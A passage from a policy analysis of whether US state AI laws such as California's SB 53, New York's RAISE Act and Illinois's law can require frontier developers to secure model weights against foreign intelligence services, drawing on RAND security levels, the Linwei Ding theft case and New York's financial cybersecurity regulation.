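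xAI's complaint in Colorado raised compelled speech too, but much of it concerned having to change what its Grok model told users. Securing weights doesn't change a model's answers at all. SB 1047's security clause would have been safer on this ground than the law that replaced it, because a direct order to protect a file regulates conduct. California made its second attempt easier to pass by relying on publication, but publication is also what exposes the law to a First Amendment challenge.

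### Interference in foreign affairs

The Constitution leaves foreign relations to the federal government, and courts sometimes strike down state laws that interfere. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them, and the state's tougher law undermined that flexibility.

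*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to the frontier laws because it involved a disclosure requirement. California had ordered insurers to publish information about policies that they or related companies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. The president had reached agreements with European governments to handle such claims through an international commission. The Court held, five to four, that California's law interfered with the president's approach, even though it required only disclosure.

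A developer could use *Garamendi* to argue that weight security is partly a matter of defending against foreign intelligence services. A state that made companies disclose their defenses, or announced that a particular government had stolen a model, might disrupt federal diplomacy or an investigation. This argument would be strongest if the state rule conflicted with a formal agreement the president had made with another country about AI theft.

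The state laws avoid most of this difficulty. They don't name any country, penalize trade with one or require state officials to decide which government was responsible for an attack. They apply the same framework whether the thief is a foreign spy, a criminal or an employee. *Crosby* also depended on a conflict between a state law and a federal statute, and no comparable federal statute governs commercial weight security. SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats would have made the connection with foreign governments more visible, but the bill would still only have regulated how carefully companies protect their own property. A state law that ordered retaliation against a foreign government would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

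### Where the state laws give way themselves

A clause in SB 53 makes the law inapplicable "to the extent" that federal law preempts it. The clause has little legal effect, because a valid federal statute would prevail without it, as it would in New York and Illinois whatever their own laws provide. But the phrase "to the extent" indicates that the legislature wanted the rest of the law to remain in force if Congress displaced one part.

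Under a second clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defense contract prohibited a company from disclosing how it protected a military copy of a model, the company could omit those details from its California framework. It would still have to describe how it secured its commercial copies. A contract that only required stronger security would not create a strict conflict, since the company could comply with both.

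SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. Its reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the substitute must declare this to the office. Failing to follow the federal standard then violates California law, so nonbinding federal guidance could become enforceable against a developer that chooses to use it.

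The existing federal rule on disclosing cybersecurity incidents to investors would probably not qualify, because its purpose is to protect shareholders. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would qualify easily. If California designated it, companies using that route would have to report stolen weights even if no one had been hurt yet, which would give the state an earlier trigger without amending SB 53. The reports would not have to go to California, though, so the state might depend on the federal government to pass them on.

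Because New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline than California, it would be harder to find one federal rule that could substitute for all three states' rules. A federal rule that only matched California's deadline would allow much more time than New York and Illinois do, while the FRONTIER Act's deadline would match theirs. Illinois's later starting date also gives Congress more time to act before the framework and audit duties begin there.

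California's substitution clause covers only incident reporting. A developer that published a federally approved plan for securing its weights would still need a framework under California law, and would still face a state penalty for violating it. The developer could use one document for both if it met both sets of requirements, so the duplication would add little paperwork. It would also let California act if federal officials ignored a violation.

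## Can state law protect weights from a foreign government?

State law can only partly protect weights from a foreign government. Even if Congress leaves the states' authority alone, some of the defenses against a leading intelligence service exist only inside the federal government, and no state can order a company to have them. But most of the defenses are measures a developer takes in its own buildings and on its own networks, which a state can regulate. So far, states have mainly required developers to describe these measures.

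Foreign governments also differ in how hard they try. A rule that brought developers up to SL4, the level meant to withstand intelligence services' standard operations, would be well worth having, even though it would leave their models exposed to the few top-priority operations that SL5 is designed for.

### What SL4 and SL5 demand

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software for the most important protections. A developer has to isolate the stored weights, install equipment that physically limits how much data can leave, and use confidential computing, in which the chip protects data from the rest of the machine while processing it. The programs that can access the weights have to be few and simple enough for specialists to check by hand. Because a leading intelligence service may know about software flaws years before the public does, RAND calls for four independent layers of security at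 SL4, up from two at SL3. SL5 requires eight. It also requires that the weights, apart from copies in production use, be kept on a network with no outside connection and protected as strictly as the government's most sensitive intelligence.

All this slows everyday work. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. As a partial solution, RAND suggested letting researchers use the weights through restricted software that makes copying difficult.

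The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. It proposes a sealed network containing separate enclaves, which hold the weights and run only tested and approved code. Each enclave has a deliberately narrow outbound connection, and anything too large for it must travel on encrypted storage devices. The draft acknowledges that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

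Developers can't get these defenses quickly just by spending more money. The buildings have to meet the government's specifications for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. Commercial AI chips still lack some of the necessary protections, and chipmakers need years to add them. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

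Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, has since proposed a federal program to reach Security Level 5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would first test the idea in small pilot projects, then own the full-scale facilities and run them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 facility for running finished models. Such a facility would have limited connections, fixed software and very few people inside. It might suit an intelligence agency, but it would not suit a company with millions of online customers or protect a model during training.

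Several security measures depend on the federal government, no matter how much a company spends. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five-tier staff vetting scheme as the closest a private company can get to government security clearances, and leave open whether it is good enough. A company can interview references and watch for odd behavior, but it cannot check a candidate against classified files. Nevo also wants intelligence agencies to collect information on plots against AI systems, grant key employees the clearances they need to receive warnings, and run quarterly test attacks on the most important systems using techniques that commercial testers don't have.

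### How far developers are from that standard

Published estimates put the leading developers at least one level short of SL4, though they have improved. In May 2025, the speaker in *Security* guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated them at about SL3, with a few SL4 measures in place. Anthropic, for example, allowed only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also capped outbound traffic, but enforced the cap in its network rather than in hardware, as SL4 requires.

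Other assessments are harsher. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino judge that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as governments, which would put them below a solid SL3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that some developers have made no public security commitments. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

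None of these judgments comes from a published inspection, so the true level could be somewhat higher or lower. Recent lapses suggest caution about the higher figures. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, an unauthorized group used an outside contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its restricted release began. Reaching a model is different from copying its weights, but a foreign intelligence service doesn't need its best techniques if a contractor's account is enough.

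### What governments are known to have stolen

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, and no government theft appears to have come to light since. The two leaks that RAND counted were public postings with no known government involvement. Attackers have broken into other systems at AI companies, including Microsoft's email and, in 2023, OpenAI's internal messaging.

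This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because an intelligence service that copied a model would keep quiet about it. The developer might never notice, and even if it did, the enacted state laws would not require a report until someone was hurt.

Chinese companies can copy some of a model's capabilities without taking its weights. They use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a September warning about this from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that six firms targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The state laws' provisions on weights don't apply to distillation because no weights leave the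 developer's servers. A distilled copy is presumably less of a weapons risk than a stolen one, because it learns from answers that have already passed through the developer's filters.

The best-documented theft of AI secrets is still Linwei Ding's at Google. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, a federal judge threw out part of the conviction, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

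Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage part of the case. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence could not show Ding "knew or intended" that the Chinese government would benefit. The finding covered May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding was copying the files. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government-backed talent program, which looks like his clearest link to the state, until later in 2023. By then he had founded a company in China to build systems for training large models, and prosecutors said an intern used his Google badge to make it look like he was at the office.

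On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, that exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The State Department imposed the sanctions while Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

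In the Ding case, federal prosecutors had subpoenas, the FBI and a cooperative victim, and they still could not prove that Ding meant to help a government. A state rule that applied only to theft by foreign governments would therefore almost never apply in time, so the enacted laws are right to cover insiders and outsiders whoever they work for. Ding also had permission to see much of what he took, which was know-how about chips and data centers. RAND considers such know-how far harder to contain than weights, and the laws' requirement to describe how a company secures unreleased weights would not necessarily have covered it.

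### A foreign operation in four stages

If a foreign intelligence service tries to copy a model that can help people make biological weapons, what state and federal authorities can do varies considerably with the stage of the operation.

| Stage | What a state can do | What only federal agencies can do | What the enacted laws provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Require controls, tests and audits; adjust its own employment law | Grant clearances; check staff against classified files | A published framework; in Illinois, a compliance audit from 2028 |
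| Detection | Require monitoring and records; pass on tips | Spy on the foreign service; run counterintelligence | Protection for some employees who speak up; no monitoring standard |
| Response | Demand notice; seek court orders; prosecute an insider | Impose sanctions; negotiate; disrupt servers abroad | A report after a death or injury |
| Aftermath | Watch for outbreaks; order quarantines; run the local emergency response | Release the national medical stockpile; fund new vaccines | Yearly anonymized summaries; penalties for broken promises |

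A state could require nearly every SL4 measure on RAND's list, because the measures concern buildings, equipment, software and staff. It could also help a little with vetting. California bars most employers from asking about criminal convictions before they make a conditional job offer, and the legislature could write an exception for people who handle dangerous models. Nevo suggests that better screening may need such changes to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. But a state can't waive federal law against discrimination by national origin, and it has no records of whether a foreign intelligence service has approached an applicant.

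States are weakest at detection. California's Cybersecurity Integration Center belongs to the Office of Emergency Services, which also receives reports under SB 53. New York has a Joint Security Operations Center in Brooklyn, and Illinois has a terrorism and intelligence center run by the State Police. These centers share warnings and help protect public agencies. Some of their staff hold federal clearances, but they can't simply repeat a classified warning to a company whose employees lack them. The centers also don't intercept foreign communications or recruit spies, as a government might do to learn of an operation before it reaches the developer.

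Rosen and Covino want the NSA's AI Security Center to offer frontier developers voluntary help with detecting threats, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to gather risk information from across the government. If those programs existed, a state center could help by connecting smaller developers with them, but it could not replace them.

A developer that discovers an intrusion is largely responsible for the first hours of the response, when it has to cut off the intruder, preserve the records and call the FBI. A governor can call up cyber specialists from the National Guard, as Minnesota's did after an attack on the city of St. Paul in 2025, but a private company would have to agree to their help. State prosecutors can also charge an insider who is still in the country. California's own laws against trade secret theft and computer intrusion don't require proof that a foreign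 government benefited, which is the point on which the federal espionage case against Ding failed.

A state can do very little to a foreign government. Missouri sued China over the COVID-19 pandemic and in 2025 won a default judgment of about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment. China didn't appear in court, and collecting such a judgment is much harder than winning it. Sanctions are more practical, but they are a federal power, and in Ding's case they came more than three years after he stopped copying files.

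States matter most if someone uses a stolen model to make a weapon. State and local laboratories do much of the country's testing for suspected biological agents, and state health officials have the main legal power to order quarantines. After a chemical attack, local hospitals and ambulance crews would treat the first victims. They would rely on federal supplies, including nerve agent antidotes already stored around the country, but could not wait for federal staff to arrive.

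A warning about stolen weights would help these agencies only modestly, because it would not identify the weapon or the target. A health department could still ask laboratories to process unusual results faster and check that hospitals know where the antidotes are. It might also get some idea of what to look for. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The office could compare those summaries with a report that a particular model had been stolen, but under the law's present definition of a reportable incident, the report might arrive after the first patients had fallen ill.

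Even a successful defense of the weights would only delay the capability's spread. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after someone first demonstrates it, giving steadily more actors a reason to acquire it. Public health agencies, among others, can use the delay.

### New York's rules for financial companies

A state can regulate the security of companies that foreign intelligence services attack, and New York has done so since 2017. Its Department of Financial Services applies a cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500, to the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses. The regulation's introduction lists nation-states first among the threats that prompted it.

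The regulation is much more specific than SB 53. A company must assess its risks, appoint a qualified security chief, limit access to sensitive information, encrypt that information, require multi-factor authentication and run a penetration test at least once a year. Amendments adopted in 2023 also require independent audits and stronger monitoring at the largest companies. A company must notify the department within 72 hours of certain incidents, including those reasonably likely to do material harm to its operations, even if nobody has been injured. Each year, its highest-ranking executive and its security chief must sign either a certification that the company materially complied or an admission that it did not.

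The department enforces these rules. In November 2024, the department and the state's attorney general obtained $11.3 million from the insurers Geico and Travelers over security failures that exposed drivers' information. Two months later, PayPal agreed to pay $2 million. These cases show that the state can find and punish violations, but also that some large companies still fell short years after the regulation took effect.

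The closest thing to a test against a foreign government came in December 2020, when a private security company discovered that hackers had used software from the Texas company SolarWinds to enter organizations around the world. The United States later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Several federal agencies were among the victims, even though the federal government has an intelligence community to help protect it. New York's department quickly told its companies to report whether they were affected. In April 2021, it reported that 94 percent of those affected had disconnected or fixed the vulnerable systems within three days of the public announcement, but that some were generally too slow to install security updates.

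That is decent evidence that a state regulator can get a fast response from an industry, but weaker evidence that the regulation kept spies out. The intruders may have had little interest in New York insurers, and the department was judging its own program. Banks also answer to federal examiners and have strong reasons to protect their money, so the regulation's effect would be hard to isolate even with good data. The Federal Trade Commission drew heavily on the regulation when it tightened its own security rule for financial companies in 2021, which is one sign of the regulation's quality.

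The comparison is limited because most of the controls in 23 NYCRR 500 would belong at about SL2 on RAND's scale, and some at SL3. States also mostly did not create the older security regimes for industries where a failure could kill many people. RAND reviewed those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and found that federal agencies or industry bodies had set them up because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The finding supports common, enforced standards, but it doesn't show that a state should write them for threats from abroad.

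New York has one practical advantage, which is that the office that will administer the RAISE Act is part of the department that has spent nearly a decade enforcing the financial rules. The office can draw on that experience, but for now it can't take the same approach, because the act gives it no clear power to order security controls.

### The case against relying on states

States have little intelligence about foreign threats, which weakens some of the duties they could impose on developers much more than others. A state can require two people to approve access to a model's weights without knowing which foreign service is interested in the model. But it would need classified knowledge to decide whether a developer had done enough to resist a particular top-priority operation, so a sensible state rule would leave that decision to federal agencies.

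Disclosure is a more awkward problem for the laws as written. When a company publishes a framework saying it defends against criminals and most insiders, foreign governments also learn that it doesn't claim to stop them. A capable intelligence service probably learns little from this that it couldn't find out anyway, and the laws allow companies to redact sensitive details. The risk would grow if states responded to vague frameworks by requiring companies to publish more detail. New York's financial regulation avoids this because banks certify their compliance to the department without publishing their security programs. A regulator's files can be stolen too, so the state would do better to read the most sensitive documents at the developer's office. Illinois will let companies require their auditors to do this.

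The most serious objection is that a developer can openly say it doesn't defend against foreign governments and still comply with the enacted laws. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that protection against theft by governments will probably become necessary later. The evaluation gave Anthropic 10 percent on one criterion because it had stated no numerical threshold for its containment measures.

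### What stronger state rules could add

The easiest improvement would be to require developers to report serious thefts without waiting for someone to be hurt. The state would keep the report confidential and pass it to the FBI, which may be able to connect the theft with intrusions at other companies. A developer might tell the FBI anyway, but it has reasons to stay quiet, including its share price and its reputation with customers. The duty would not help with thefts that nobody detects, and a leading foreign intelligence service would try hard to avoid detection. But without the duty, neither the emergency office nor the health department has any assured way of learning about the thefts that developers do detect.

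A state could also require developers to hire professionals to try to steal the weights. New York already requires financial companies to test their defenses every year, and RAND's SL3 list includes a well-funded outside team that knows the system's design and tests for malicious insiders. At SL4, the testers try to extract the weights. A developer that passed could claim to resist ordinary operations, but not much more. The developer should have a deadline for fixing what the testers find, and should have to show the results to the regulator but not publish them.

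A minimum standard would raise protection the most, particularly if it became stricter as a model became more useful for weapons. A statute might require SL3 for any model that gives substantial help with known chemical or biological weapons, and SL4 by a fixed date for one that helps with novel weapons. This would change some companies' plans, since Google DeepMind's 2025 policy aimed only at SL2 for models near its weapons threshold. Nevo points out that a developer spending heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. A minimum standard would ease this problem because all covered companies would bear the cost, although foreign rivals outside the law's reach would not.

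The main difficulty is writing the standard. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that none existed specifically for AI data centers and proposed one that would start with current best practice and rise in phases to the level needed to defend against governments. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, except for classified sites, existing data center standards rarely include enough protection against signals leaking from equipment. Better options are being developed. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July workshop included a RAND standard for SL3, Thiergart's work on SL5 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST has also issued a first draft of its own analysis, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A state could wait for one of these and adopt it by reference, which would be wiser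 than asking a legislative committee to write technical requirements.

A capability-based standard would tempt developers not to look hard for dangerous capabilities. Outside testing of the model's weapons knowledge would reduce this temptation, and so would a rule that treats an untested frontier model as dangerous until somebody shows otherwise. SL5 shouldn't be a general requirement yet, because nobody has shown how to train and sell models under it. A state could reasonably ask developers of the most dangerous models for a plan with dates for reaching it, since the necessary buildings and chips take a long time to produce.

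Liability would add the least protection against a foreign government. A state could let victims sue a developer whose poor security allowed the theft, but they would have to prove that the model was stolen, that their attackers used the stolen copy, and that better defenses would have stopped a professional intelligence service. A government that stole the model to speed up its own AI research might never injure anyone in a way a court could trace. Insurers often push customers who face liability to improve their security, but they may not want to cover this risk. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude some losses from government-backed attacks. A fixed penalty for failing to meet the security standard, payable whether or not a theft occurs, would avoid most of these problems of proof.
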